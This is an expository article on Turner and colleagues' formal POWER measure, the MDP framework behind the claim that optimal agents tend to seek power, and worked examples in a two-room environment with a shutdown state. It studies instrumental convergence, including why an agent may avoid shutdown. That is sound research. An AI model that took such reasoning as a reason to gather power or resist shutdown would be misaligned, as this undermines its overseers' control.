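# Turner's POWER and how it depends on the assumed distribution of reward functions

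## Agents, rewards and power as general ability

POWER is a mathematical measure of an agent's ability to achieve goals in general from a given situation. The capitals distinguish it from power in the ordinary sense. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) defined it in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, a paper about idealized agents that always choose the best action for their goal. To compute POWER, one takes a range of possible goals, finds how well the agent could do at each one from that situation, and averages the results.

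Turner's POWER measures how much control a situation gives an agent when nobody knows the agent's goals. People make similar judgements every day. They consider someone with savings better placed than someone without, and someone in a cell worse placed than someone on the street, usually without asking about their plans. These judgements rest on unspoken assumptions about people's surroundings and goals. In the plain-language companion post to the paper, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner points out that banknotes would be little help to a person living alone near Alpha Centauri. Similarly, a prisoner who wants only to stay put loses nothing by being locked in. Computing POWER requires stating such assumptions explicitly, including how much weight each goal gets, and the result depends heavily on that weighting.

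### The instrumental convergence thesis

The question came out of an argument about artificial intelligence in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate aims would raise an agent's chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discussed five: staying in existence, keeping one's present final goals, improving one's own reasoning, developing better technology and acquiring more resources. For example, a machine whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi doesn't value survival for its own sake, but it will calculate more decimals if it keeps running. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow describes the position as humility about which ends a superintelligence will have, with less humility about which means it will use.

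Bostrom qualified the thesis. An agent with reliable expert advisers may have little use for more knowledge of its own, and an agent that arrives after its rivals have taken all the resources may gain nothing by trying to expand. Which means are useful to an agent therefore depends on its situation as well as its goals.

Power is not on Bostrom's list. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) notes that the concept has little explicit role either there or in Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the essay that started this line of thought, and that later writers named power as a convergent goal. This was a natural step, because survival, information and resources all add to an agent's power to achieve its goals. A measure of power might therefore cover most of the list.

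Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that artificial intelligence never had to evolve, and so never acquired the survival instinct behind the impulse to dominate. Bostrom's version of the thesis does not depend on instinct. He disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because we don't say people have a drive to fill in their tax returns, even though doing so serves most of their goals. If the thesis is sound, it should hold for an agent with no instincts, and it should be possible to prove something about it in a bare mathematical model. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) set out to do that in the preprint of *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, where they attributed power-seeking to the structure of the decision problem. In one version of the preprint, they suggested the new name "robust instrumentality", because the thesis mentions no process that converges.

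Turner came to the subject through more practical work on attainable utility preservation, a method he devised with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli to keep an agent from doing damage that its designers forgot to forbid. The agent pursues its stated goal but is penalized whenever it changes its ability to achieve a set of other goals, which the designers generate at random. In one test environment, the agent can push a box irreversibly into a corner or take a slightly longer route, and the penalty is meant to make the longer route worthwhile. Turner told AXRP, a podcast on AI risk research, that he had lacked a formal explanation of why the ability to pursue random goals should be related to side effects that people care about. He wrote the paper on power to find one.

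The paper changed considerably before publication. The 2019 preprint dealt with farsighted agents, which weigh distant rewards almost as heavily as near ones, and made "neutral" assumptions about their goals, under which no situation is more likely than another to be the rewarding one. In July 2021 Turner added a note to the companion post that the theorems no longer needed those neutral assumptions. The version that Turner, Logan Smith, Rohin Shah, Andrew Critch and Tadepalli presented later that year at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, relies on symmetries in the environment instead. In 2023 Turner added another note to the same post, calling it "practically irrelevant to alignment", the problem of making AI systems do what people intend.

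### Power as a capacity

Turner and colleagues treat power as the ability to achieve goals in general, which they identify with the dispositional view in philosophy. On that view, an agent has power whether or not it ever uses it, much as a glass is fragile before anyone drops it. Faridun Sattarov's *Power and Technology* (2019), which the companion post quotes, describes this power as an ability or potential to bring about "relevant social, political, or moral outcomes". The formal measure has no such relevance requirement and counts any outcome that some goal can favour, even one with no political importance. Turner also appeals to ordinary language, noting that the French *pouvoir* is both the verb "to be able" and the noun "power".

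*The Grammar of Social Power* (Abizadeh, 2021) describes a dispute between theorists who reduce all social power to power over other people and theorists who start from the power to bring about outcomes. Abizadeh sides with the second group, and POWER fits that group's conception too. Its model contains a single agent and represents other people only through how the environment responds to that agent's actions. A high POWER score therefore does not by itself mean that anyone else has lost control. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they do not yet formally understand whether, when or why POWER-seeking agents tend to disempower others.

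### States, actions and rewards

The paper defines "ability to achieve goals" precisely using the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model in reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act to collect reward. An MDP has a finite set of states, which are the situations the agent can be in, and a finite set of actions. For every state and action, a transition function $T$ gives the probability of each possible next state. That probability depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. The agent sees the full state.

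The companion post illustrates this with the video game Pac-Man. The state is what the screen shows, and the actions are the moves. After a ghast catches the player, the game stays on a "game over" screen whatever the player presses. A state that no action can leave is a terminal state, and models of practical tasks often use one to represent an agent's shutdown. Turner and colleagues treat two actions in the same state as one if they lead to the same next states with the same probabilities, because a different button with the same effect doesn't add a choice.

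A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. A reward function $R$ assigns a number to every state and represents one possible goal. Pac-Man's usual scoring is only one way to attach rewards to the game. One could keep the same maze and ghosts but reward entirely different screens, including the "game over" screen. The opening question can be answered only because the rules are separate from the goal, so the analyst can fix the states, actions and transitions and then vary $R$.

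The agent collects the reward of its present state at each step and goes on forever, so a plain sum of rewards could be infinite. Discounting prevents this by multiplying a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now by $\gamma^t$, where the discount rate $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.5$, a reward on the next step is worth half as much as one now, and a reward two steps away is worth a quarter as much. The agent is farsighted when $\gamma$ is near 1 and gives almost no weight to rewards beyond the next step or two when $\gamma$ is near 0.

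The value of a state $s$ under a policy $\pi$ is the discounted reward that the agent can expect if it starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$. The optimal value is the largest value that any policy achieves:

$$V_R^*(s,\gamma)=\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t)\ \middle|\ s_0=s,\ \text{actions follow }\pi\right]$$

Here $s_t$ is the state after $t$ steps, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over any randomness in the transitions. An agent that can earn a reward of 1 at every step, starting now, has an optimal value of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 2 at $\gamma=0.5$ and 10 at $\gamma=0.9$.

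Optimal value ignores how hard the best policy is to find, so it stretches the ordinary meaning of ability. Some policy has a person pick the winning lottery ticket, but Turner and colleagues remark that it seems wrong to say the person has the power to win. Their main theory uses optimal value, though an appendix sketches a variant that uses the best policy the agent actually knows. Under that variant, an agent gains power by learning about its environment as well as by moving to a better state.

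### Two rooms and a shutdown state

A small environment from the 2021 paper illustrates most of the ideas. It has eight states and no randomness. From the start, the agent can go to a terminal state, the entry of a left room or the entry of a right room. Each entry leads to the two states of its room, and no path leads back out. The names below replace the symbols in the original diagram, and "shutdown" is an interpretation of its terminal state.

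| Present state | Possible next states |
|---|---|
| Start | Shutdown, left entry, right entry |
| Shutdown | Shutdown |
| Left entry | Upper left, lower left |
| Upper left | Lower left |
| Lower left | Lower left, upper left |
| Right entry | Upper right, lower right |
| Upper right | Upper right, lower right |
| Lower right | Lower right, upper right |

The rooms differ only in whether the agent can stay in the upper state. In the right room it can stay there indefinitely, but in the left room it has to leave on the next step. It can stay in the lower state of either room.

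Nothing in the set-up makes shutdown bad, and some goals favour it. Suppose that the shutdown state has a reward of 0.6, the upper-right state has a reward of 1, and every other state has 0. The agent can reach the shutdown state in one step or the upper-right state in two. At $\gamma=0.5$, shutting down is worth $0.6\times(0.5+0.25+\dots)=0.6$, while going right is worth $0.25+0.125+\dots=0.5$, so the optimal policy shuts the agent down. At $\gamma=0.9$, the same sums come to 5.4 and 8.1, so the optimal policy goes right. The optimal policy changes because the agent is more patient at the higher $\gamma$, even though its goal is the same.

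Intuitively, the lower-right state offers more control than the lower-left one, because the agent can do everything there that it could do on the left and can also settle in the upper state. Counting reachable states misses this, and so does an older measure of control called empowerment. *Empowerment – an Introduction* (2014), an overview by Christoph Salge, Cornelius Glackin and Daniel Polani, defines empowerment as the greatest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry about what it will observe $n$ steps later. In a world without randomness, this is the logarithm of the number of observable states the agent can reach in $n$ steps. That number is two from both the lower-left and the lower-right state, for any $n$ from 1 upwards, so their empowerment is equal. Turner and colleagues object to empowerment on similar grounds. They add that the choice of $n$ is arbitrary, and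 that in one of their examples the score depends on whether $n$ is odd or even.

Optimal value does reflect the difference. Suppose both upper states have a reward of 1 and every other state has a reward of 0, with $\gamma=0.9$. From the lower-right state, the agent can move up and stay there, for a value of 9. From the lower-left state, it can at best move back and forth, collecting the reward every second step, for a value of about 4.7. Whenever the two rooms have matching rewards, the lower-right state is worth at least as much as the lower-left one.

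Rewards need not match, however. Turner and colleagues consider a reward function that gives 1 in both left-room states and 0 everywhere else. At $\gamma=0.9$, the lower-left state is then worth 10 and the lower-right state is worth 0, because an agent in the right room can never leave it. Being able to settle in either right-room state doesn't help the agent when neither gives any reward. Comparing the lower-left and lower-right states without assuming a particular goal therefore requires combining many reward functions and choosing how much weight to give each.

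## How POWER is defined and calculated

Turner and colleagues place a probability distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over reward functions, which sets how much weight each goal gets. The mean of a state's optimal value under this distribution is its average optimal value, written $V^*_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma)$. Rewards must lie between fixed limits so that this mean exists.

The agent picks the best policy for each reward function separately, and the values of those policies are then averaged. This order matters because if the agent had to commit to one policy before learning its goal, and every state's reward had the same average, every policy would do equally well on average from every state. A dead end would then score as high as a state with many options. Average optimal value can differ between these states because it reflects how far the agent can adapt its behaviour to whichever goal it has.

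### From average value to POWER

Average optimal value has two defects as a measure of control. It includes the reward for the state the agent is already in, which the agent can do nothing about. It also tends to grow without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1, just as the value $1/(1-\gamma)$ of a steady reward of 1 does. POWER corrects both:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

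Here $R\sim\mathcal{D}$ means that the reward function $R$ is drawn at random from $\mathcal{D}$. For each reward function, the formula takes the highest total discounted reward that the agent can expect from state $s$ and subtracts the reward for being in $s$ now. POWER is the average of this difference over the distribution, multiplied by $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$.

The factor $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$ normalizes the discount weights left after the present reward is subtracted. Those weights, $\gamma+\gamma^2+\gamma^3+\dots$, add up to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, so multiplying by the factor makes them add up to 1. POWER is therefore a weighted average of the rewards an optimal agent collects from the next step onwards, with nearer steps counting for more. If every future reward is 0.7, POWER is 0.7 at any discount rate. The formula is undefined at $\gamma=0$ and $\gamma=1$, but Turner and colleagues prove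 that POWER has a limit as $\gamma$ approaches each value, and they use those limits to define POWER there.

Only the reward for the present moment drops out. If the agent stays in $s$ or comes back to it, the later visits count.

*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) uses the same definition in a rearranged form:

$$V^*_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma)=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma)+\bar{R}(s)$$

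Here $\bar{R}(s)$ is the average reward of state $s$ under the distribution. When all states have the same average reward, average optimal value and POWER rank them identically at any given $\gamma$. Otherwise the rankings can differ. For example, a bonus for standing in the left entry of the two-room environment raises that state's average optimal value but doesn't change its POWER, because the agent can never return to collect the bonus.

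The rearranged form also suggests reading POWER as a measure of how good a state is for an agent waiting to learn its goal. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* considers an agent that has to act for a while before it is told its goal. To do well, it has to trade off the average reward it collects while waiting against its POWER when it learns the goal.

### Three states in the two-room environment

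Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently from the uniform distribution on $[0,1]$, which is the maximum-entropy distribution on that interval. The calculations use only two facts about these draws: a single draw has mean 1/2, and the larger of two draws has mean 2/3. The second fact holds because the larger draw is at most $x$ exactly when both draws are, which has probability $x^2$, so its density is $2x$ and its mean is $\int_0^1 2x^2\,dx=2/3$.

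In the shutdown state, the agent can only stay where it is and collect the same reward forever. The weighted average of its future rewards is therefore that reward, so POWER equals the mean of a single draw, 1/2.

From the lower-right state, the agent can stay where it is or move up and stay there. It picks whichever state has the higher reward and collects that reward at every future step. The POWER of the lower-right state is therefore the mean of the larger of two reward draws, which is 2/3.

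**Lower left.** Call the lower state's reward $a$ and the upper state's reward $b$. If $a$ is larger, the agent stays put and receives $a$ at every step. If $b$ is larger, it moves back and forth and receives $b, a, b, a$ and so on. In both cases it gets the larger of the two rewards on the next step and $a$ on the step after that, and then the pattern repeats. The first of each pair of steps carries weight 1 relative to the second's weight $\gamma$, and the rewards on those steps average 2/3 and 1/2. This gives

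$$\text{POWER}(\text{lower left},\gamma)=\frac{\frac{2}{3}+\frac{1}{2}\gamma}{1+\gamma}$$

The left-room value depends on the discount rate $\gamma$ because the agent can visit the upper state only every second step. This value lies between the other two for any $\gamma$ strictly between 0 and 1.

| State | Average optimal value, γ = 0.9 | Average optimal value, γ = 0.99 | POWER, γ = 0.9 | POWER, γ = 0.99 |
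|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 5.0 | 50.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Lower left | 5.8 | 58.3 | 0.588 | 0.584 |
| Lower right | 6.5 | 66.5 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

Average optimal value rises about tenfold between the two discount rates even though the environment stays the same, while POWER barely moves.

POWER leaves out the present reward, so two states with the same possible next states have the same POWER. The left entry therefore has the same POWER as the lower-left state, and the right entry and the upper-right state have the same POWER as the lower-right state, so these three states need no new calculation.

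### Visit distributions

The same calculation works in any environment if one keeps track of where each policy takes the agent. A visit distribution is a list with one number per state, giving the discounted count of the agent's visits to that state when it follows a policy $\pi$ from a starting state $s$:

$$\mathbf{f}^{\pi,s}(\gamma)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{e}_{s_t}\right]$$

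The symbol $\mathbf{e}_{s_t}$ is a list with a 1 for the state the agent occupies after $t$ steps and a 0 for every other state. The discounted visit counts in a visit distribution add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$ rather than 1. At $\gamma=0.9$, an agent that stays in the lower-left state has a count of 10 there. An agent that starts there and alternates between the lower and upper states has a count of about 5.26 for the lower state and 4.74 for the upper one.

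The value of a policy is the sum of each state's count times its reward. If $\mathbf{r}$ is the list of rewards, this sum is $\mathbf{f}^\top\mathbf{r}$, a linear function of the rewards. The optimal value is the largest value of $\mathbf{f}^\top\mathbf{r}$ over all the visit distributions $\mathbf{f}$ available from $s$.

To get from there to POWER, replace each visit distribution with a list of weights, $\mathbf{w}=(1-\gamma)(\mathbf{f}-\mathbf{e}_s)/\gamma$. Subtracting $\mathbf{e}_s$ removes the agent's presence in $s$ at the start, and the rescaling makes the remaining counts add up to 1. If $W(s)$ is the set of weight lists available from $s$, then

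$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma)=\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{r}\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\mathbf{w}\in W(s)}\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{r}\right]$$

For the two rooms at $\gamma=0.9$, the weights are as follows.

| Starting state | Behaviour | Weight on lower state | Weight on upper state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower left | Stay | 1 | 0 |
| Lower left | Alternate | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Lower right | Stay | 1 | 0 |
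| Lower right | Alternate | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Lower right | Move up and stay | 0 | 1 |

Each row of the table gives a score for each set of rewards. The agent learns the rewards and picks the available row with the highest score. POWER is the average of that highest score over the assumed distribution of rewards.

Alternating in the right room never beats both of the alternatives, because its score always lies between theirs. Turner and colleagues call a visit distribution dominated when no reward function makes it the only best choice. In the left room alternating is not dominated, since nothing else there puts weight on the upper state. Deleting a dominated distribution leaves POWER unchanged, so POWER depends on which non-dominated visit distributions the agent can reach, however many intermediate ones there are. With the reward distribution fixed, adding a visit distribution can't lower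 a state's POWER, because the maximum of a longer list is at least as large.

### Limits on POWER, and POWER-seeking actions

No policy can do better than collect the highest reward in the whole environment at every future step. Turner and colleagues turn this into an upper bound:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma)\le\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{s'\in\mathcal{S}}R(s')\right]$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of all states. A state reaches the bound if the agent can move from it to any state in one step with certainty and can stay in any state it chooses.

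The largest of $n$ uniform draws averages $n/(n+1)$, so the upper bound for the eight-state environment is 8/9, or about 0.89. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) proves that when rewards are independent draws from one continuous distribution, POWER is never less than the mean of a single draw. When $\gamma$ is strictly between 0 and 1, a state has this minimum POWER only if it has a single visit distribution. The shutdown state has a single visit distribution, and its POWER of 1/2 is the minimum under uniform rewards.

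These limits might suggest a cut-off above which an agent counts as powerful, but Turner and colleagues set none. Their definition of POWER-seeking compares two actions available in the same state. Action $a$ seeks more POWER than action $a'$ when

$$\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T(s,a)}\left[\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s',\gamma)\right]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T(s,a')}\left[\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s',\gamma)\right]$$

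One action seeks more POWER than another if the states it may lead to have higher average POWER. At $\gamma=0.9$, the three actions at the start of the two-room environment lead to shutdown (POWER 0.5), the left entry (0.588) and the right entry (0.667). Going left seeks more POWER than shutting down and less than going right, so whether it counts as POWER-seeking depends on which alternative it is compared with.

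When an action's result is random, the definition weights the POWER of each possible next state by its probability. Suppose the start state had a fourth action that led to shutdown or to the right entry with equal probability. Its expected POWER would be 7/12, or about 0.583, so going left would seek slightly more POWER than the fourth action would.

The inequality in the definition isn't strict, so two actions with equal expected POWER each count as seeking "more" than the other. This is only a quirk of the wording. The definition classifies an action by the states that follow it, regardless of why the agent chose it.

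### Why values under different distributions are not comparable

Multiplying every reward by a positive number $c$ and adding a constant $k$ changes none of the agent's optimal policies. The goals are the same goals in different units. POWER nevertheless changes, and the formula shows by how much. The optimal value becomes $cV^*_R(s,\gamma)+k/(1-\gamma)$, because the agent now receives an extra $k$ at every step. The reward for the present state becomes $cR(s)+k$. Subtracting and rescaling gives

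$$\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\left(c\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}k\right)=c\cdot\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]+k$$

and averaging over reward functions turns POWER into $c\cdot\text{POWER}+k$. In the two-room environment at $\gamma=0.9$, this has the following effect.

| Range of the uniform rewards | Shutdown | Lower left | Lower right |
|---|---|---|---|
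| 0 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| 0 to 10 | 5.00 | 5.88 | 6.67 |
| −1 to 1 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| 10 to 11 | 10.50 | 10.59 | 10.67 |

The states rank the same in every row, but a POWER of 5 under one distribution doesn't make a shut-down agent better placed than an agent with a POWER of 0.67 under another. Ratios also mean little, since the lower-right state has a third more POWER than shutdown in the top row and under 2% more in the bottom row. Relative gaps are the same in every row, with the lower-left state always about 53% of the way from shutdown to lower right. POWER is similar in this respect to temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, where the zero point and the size of a degree are conventions.

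The ranking is guaranteed not to change only if $c$ and $k$ are the same for every reward function. Suppose the distribution contains two equally likely goals. One gives a reward of 1 in the shutdown state, the other gives 1 in the lower-right state, and both give 0 everywhere else. Both states have a POWER of 1/2. Multiplying the shutdown goal's rewards by 10 raises the shutdown state's POWER to 5 and leaves the lower-right state's at 1/2, although the best policy for each goal doesn't change. A goal written in larger numbers gets more weight in the average, so POWER values depend on the units assumed for each reward function.

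### Exact calculation and sampling

To calculate POWER exactly, one divides the space of possible reward functions into regions according to which visit distribution is best, then averages over each region separately. The lower-left state needs only two regions, one where $a$ is larger and one where $b$ is. In general the regions are many-sided solids with one dimension per state, and Turner notes that both the regions and the averages over them can be hard to compute. The number of policies adds to the difficulty, since with 100 states and four actions in each, there are more than $10^{60}$ ways to assign one action to every state.

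Turner gives a shortcut for environments that branch like a tree. If the rewards on different branches are independent, the probability that the best result overall is at most $x$ is the product of the corresponding probabilities for the branches. The start state of the two-room environment has this structure. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the entries stop mattering and the agent cares only about the best average reward it can sustain. That average is at most $x$ with probability $x$ for shutdown and $x^2$ for the right room. For the left room the probability $F(x)$ is $\frac{3}{2}x^2$ when $x$ is at most 1/2 and $2x-\frac{1}{2}-\frac{1}{2}x^2$ when $x$ is larger. The start state's POWER is then

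$$1-\int_0^1 x\cdot x^2\cdot F(x)\,dx\approx 0.81$$

which is well above that of any state it leads to, since the agent still has all three branches open. Even with eight states, the integral takes some care. Turner and colleagues published code that does such calculations for small environments without randomness, and Turner conjectures, without a proof, that an efficient method exists in general.

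Estimating POWER by sampling is much easier. One draws a reward function from the distribution, solves the MDP for it, subtracts the present reward from the state's optimal value and rescales, then repeats many times and averages. A common way to solve an MDP is value iteration, which starts with a guess for the value of every state. On each sweep, it replaces each state's value with the state's reward plus $\gamma$ times the best expected value on the next step. Each solution gives the optimal value of every state, so one set of draws is enough to estimate POWER throughout the environment. Gladstone AI has released POWERplay, an open-source toolkit for estimating POWER in MDPs.

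Turner bounds the sampling error with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent bounded quantities. If rewards lie between $b$ and $c$, the probability that an estimate from $n$ draws is off by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most

$$2\exp\left(-\frac{2n\varepsilon^2}{(c-b)^2}\right)$$

For rewards between 0 and 1, about 185 draws of the reward function are enough to estimate POWER to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, and about 18,400 are enough to come within 0.01. In general, reducing the error by a factor of ten requires a hundred times as many draws. This bound doesn't depend on the number of states, but the time needed to solve the MDP for each draw does. At any fixed $\gamma$ below 1, that time grows only polynomially with the number of states and actions.

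Computing optimal values takes longer as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Each sweep of value iteration multiplies the remaining error by $\gamma$, so it needs about ten times as many sweeps at $\gamma=0.99$ as at $\gamma=0.9$. Starting from zero and stopping after 100 sweeps can leave the POWER estimate too low by 0.37 at $\gamma=0.99$, compared with less than 0.0001 at $\gamma=0.9$. Drawing more reward functions doesn't remove this error, because it affects every draw.

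Sampling error matters most when two states have similar POWER. At $\gamma=0.9$, the lower-right and lower-left states differ in POWER by about 0.079. With separate samples for each state, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees the correct order with 95% confidence after about 1,400 draws per state. The upper-left state's POWER is about 0.579, only 0.009 below the lower-left state's, so the same guarantee for that pair requires about 114,000 draws per state. With fewer draws, a colour-coded map of the environment could show a difference that is only noise, or reverse a real difference.

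These figures are worst-case guarantees, and comparisons that use the same draws for both states can be far more accurate. The upper-left and lower-left states give access to the same two rewards, except that an agent starting in the upper state has to go down first. The lower-left state therefore scores at least as high under any reward function, so no shared sample can reverse their order. Sharing draws doesn't help with the lower-left and lower-right states, because they depend on the rewards of different rooms. A sample that happens to have high rewards on the left can still wrongly rank the lower-left state higher.

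## Structured reward distributions

In the two-room environment, the shutdown state's POWER of 1/2 and the lower-right state's POWER of 2/3 are calculated assuming that each state's reward is drawn independently from the same uniform distribution, which makes the rewards independent and identically distributed (IID). Few real goals fit this assumption. A delivery company wants parcels to arrive, so some arrangements of its vans are usually better than others, and a great many are equally good. In a structured reward distribution, the rewards of different states can depend on one another or follow different distributions. Such a distribution can reverse the IID ranking of states in the same environment.

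Turner and colleagues acknowledge that "POWER is sensitive to choice of distribution", and illustrate this with single-goal distributions. Suppose the only possible goal gives a reward of 1 in the shutdown state and 0 everywhere else. A shut-down agent then collects 1 at every future step, so the shutdown state has the maximum POWER of 1. The start state also has a POWER of 1, because the agent can shut down on the next step. Every state in the two rooms has a POWER of 0. If the reward moves to the lower-right state, all three states on the right have a POWER of 1 and shutdown has 0. With a single goal there is nothing to average over, so POWER only measures how well placed the agent is to achieve that goal.

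The shutdown goal doesn't have to be certain to change the ranking. POWER is an average over reward functions, so mixing two distributions mixes their POWER values in the same proportions. If the shutdown goal has probability $p$ and the rewards are otherwise IID and uniform, then

$$\text{POWER}(\text{shutdown})=p+\tfrac{1}{2}(1-p),\qquad \text{POWER}(\text{lower right})=\tfrac{2}{3}(1-p)$$

The two are equal at $p=1/7$, where both are 4/7. If the shutdown goal has a probability above 1/7, shutdown ranks above the lower-right state.

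### Favoured states

Rewards can also stay independent while one state's reward tends to be higher than the others'. For example, designers might usually reward an agent for switching itself off when it has finished. We can model this by adding a bonus $b$ to the shutdown state's reward under every reward function, making that reward uniform between $b$ and $1+b$. A shut-down agent collects the bonus at every future step, so the shutdown state's POWER rises to $1/2+b$. The lower-right state's POWER stays at 2/3, so shutdown has higher POWER when $b$ exceeds 1/6. At $\gamma=0.9$, shutdown overtakes the lower-left state at a smaller bonus of about 0.09.

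The same bonus adds less POWER when the agent has an alternative to the favoured state. If the upper-right state gets the bonus instead, the POWER of the lower-right state becomes

$$\tfrac{2}{3}+\tfrac{b}{2}+\tfrac{b^2}{2}-\tfrac{b^3}{6}$$

for $b$ between 0 and 1. A bonus of 0.2 raises this from 0.667 to 0.785, a gain of about 0.12. On the shutdown state, the same bonus adds the full 0.2. The difference arises because an agent in the right room collects the bonus only when the upper state is the better of the two, which happens under 68% of the reward functions at $b=0.2$. A shut-down agent has nowhere else to go and collects it under all of them.

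### Correlated rewards

The ranking can change even if every state's reward, taken alone, remains uniform between 0 and 1. Suppose that with probability $q$ the two states of the right room share a single draw, and that otherwise they have independent draws. The better of the two rewards then averages 1/2 in the shared case and 2/3 in the independent case, which gives

$$\text{POWER}(\text{lower right})=\tfrac{1}{2}q+\tfrac{2}{3}(1-q)=\tfrac{2}{3}-\tfrac{q}{6}$$

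At $q=1$, the lower-right state has no more POWER than shutdown. The agent can still choose between two states, but they always give the same reward.

If the left room's rewards remain independent, the lower-right state has less POWER than the lower-left one once $q$ exceeds $\gamma/(1+\gamma)$, or about 0.47 at $\gamma=0.9$, even though the right room still offers an extra option. If both rooms have the same $q$, the lower-right state has more POWER until $q$ reaches 1, where the two are equal.

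For any two rewards $x$ and $y$, the larger one equals their average plus half the gap between them. The POWER of the lower-right state is therefore 1/2 plus half the average gap between its two rewards.

| Relation between the right room's two rewards | Average gap | POWER of the lower-right state |
|---|---|---|
| Always equal | 0 | 0.500 |
| Equal half the time, otherwise independent | 1/6 | 0.583 |
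| Independent | 1/3 | 0.667 |
| Always add up to 1 | 1/2 | 0.750 |

In the last row, a higher reward for one state means a lower reward for the other, so being able to choose between them is worth more than when the rewards are independent.

### Goals that depend on shared features

Rewards are often correlated because a goal concerns a feature that many states share. Suppose an agent can move from junction A to any of ten terminal states, and from junction B to any of three others. In both cases it picks the best one and stays there, so POWER is the average of the highest available reward. Under uniform IID rewards, that is 10/11, or about 0.91, for A and 3/4 for B.

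Now suppose the ten terminal states beyond A differ only in the colour of a wall, and no reward function in the distribution depends on wall colour. All ten states then have the same reward, and A's POWER drops to 1/2. B's three states differ in ways that do affect reward, and their rewards are still drawn independently, so B's POWER stays at 3/4, above A's. If A's ten states came in $k$ kinds with an independent reward for each kind, A's POWER would be $k/(k+1)$, so A would need at least four kinds to rank above B.

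Many goals depend on several features at once. Let $\phi(s)$ be a list of the features of state $s$, and let the reward be a weighted sum of them, $R(s)=\alpha^\top\phi(s)$. The weights $\alpha$ represent the goal, so the distribution is now over $\alpha$. If a policy gives weight $w(s)$ to each state's future visits, POWER becomes

$$\text{POWER}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\alpha}\left[\max_{\mathbf{w}\in W(s)}\alpha^\top\sum_{s'}w(s')\phi(s')\right]$$

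Two policies that produce the same average features count as a single option in this formula, even if they visit entirely different states.

POWER also depends on whether the weights can be negative. Suppose the only feature is the number of coins the agent holds. From a rich state it can settle on any number from 6 to 10, and from a poor state on any number from 0 to 5. If the value of a coin is uniform between 0 and 1, more coins are better under every goal, and the two states have POWER of 5 and 2.5. If the value is uniform between −1 and 1, fewer coins are better under half the goals. POWER is then a quarter of the difference between the largest and smallest numbers available, which gives 1 for the rich state and 1.25 for the poor one. The poor state has more POWER because its range is wider. If the agent in the rich state could throw coins away, it could settle on any number from 0 to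 10, and its POWER would rise to 2.5. In this example, extra coins are certain to increase POWER only if more coins are better under every goal or the agent can discard those it doesn't want.

### The scale of each goal

Rescaling one goal's rewards doesn't change the agent's behaviour, but it can reverse which of two states has more POWER. In one example, three equally likely goals each give a reward of 1 in a different state (shutdown, lower-right or upper-right) and 0 everywhere else. From the lower-right state, the agent can fully achieve two of these goals, so that state's POWER is 2/3. From shutdown it can achieve only one, so shutdown's POWER is 1/3. Tripling the shutdown goal's rewards raises shutdown's POWER to 1, while the lower-right state's stays at 2/3.

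In general, if goal $i$ has probability $p_i$ and someone multiplies its rewards by $c_i$, then

$$\text{POWER}(s)=\sum_i p_i c_i v_i(s)$$

where $v_i(s)$ is the POWER that state $s$ would have if the original goal $i$ were the only one. Only the products $p_i c_i$ affect the result. Apart from the units, tripling a goal's rewards is the same as making it three times as likely relative to the others. Adding a constant to one goal's rewards is harmless, because it raises the POWER of every state by the same amount.

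Putting all goals on a common scale first requires a choice of scale, which can change how states rank by POWER. Suppose one goal, with probability 0.4, rewards only the shutdown state, and another, with probability 0.6, rewards both right-room states equally. If each goal's highest reward is set to 1 and its lowest to 0, shutdown has a POWER of 0.4 and the lower-right state has 0.6. If each goal's rewards must add up to 1 across all states, the second goal gives a reward of only 0.5 in each of its two states. The lower-right state's POWER then drops to 0.3, while shutdown's stays at 0.4 and ranks first. Economists have a similar problem when they try to add up different people's satisfaction, because people's choices don't determine the units.

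### Which distribution to use

The choice of distribution determines what a POWER value means.

A neutral prior, usually the uniform IID distribution, treats no state as special. Under such a prior, POWER describes how much choice the environment offers, regardless of anyone's actual aims. This suits an argument that power-seeking comes from the structure of the environment rather than from the chosen distribution. However, a prior that is neutral about states can still be biased about what matters. At junction A, the IID distribution treats ten wall colours as ten separate things an agent might want. In a large environment, almost every goal it produces is a patternless list of numbers that nobody would think of pursuing.

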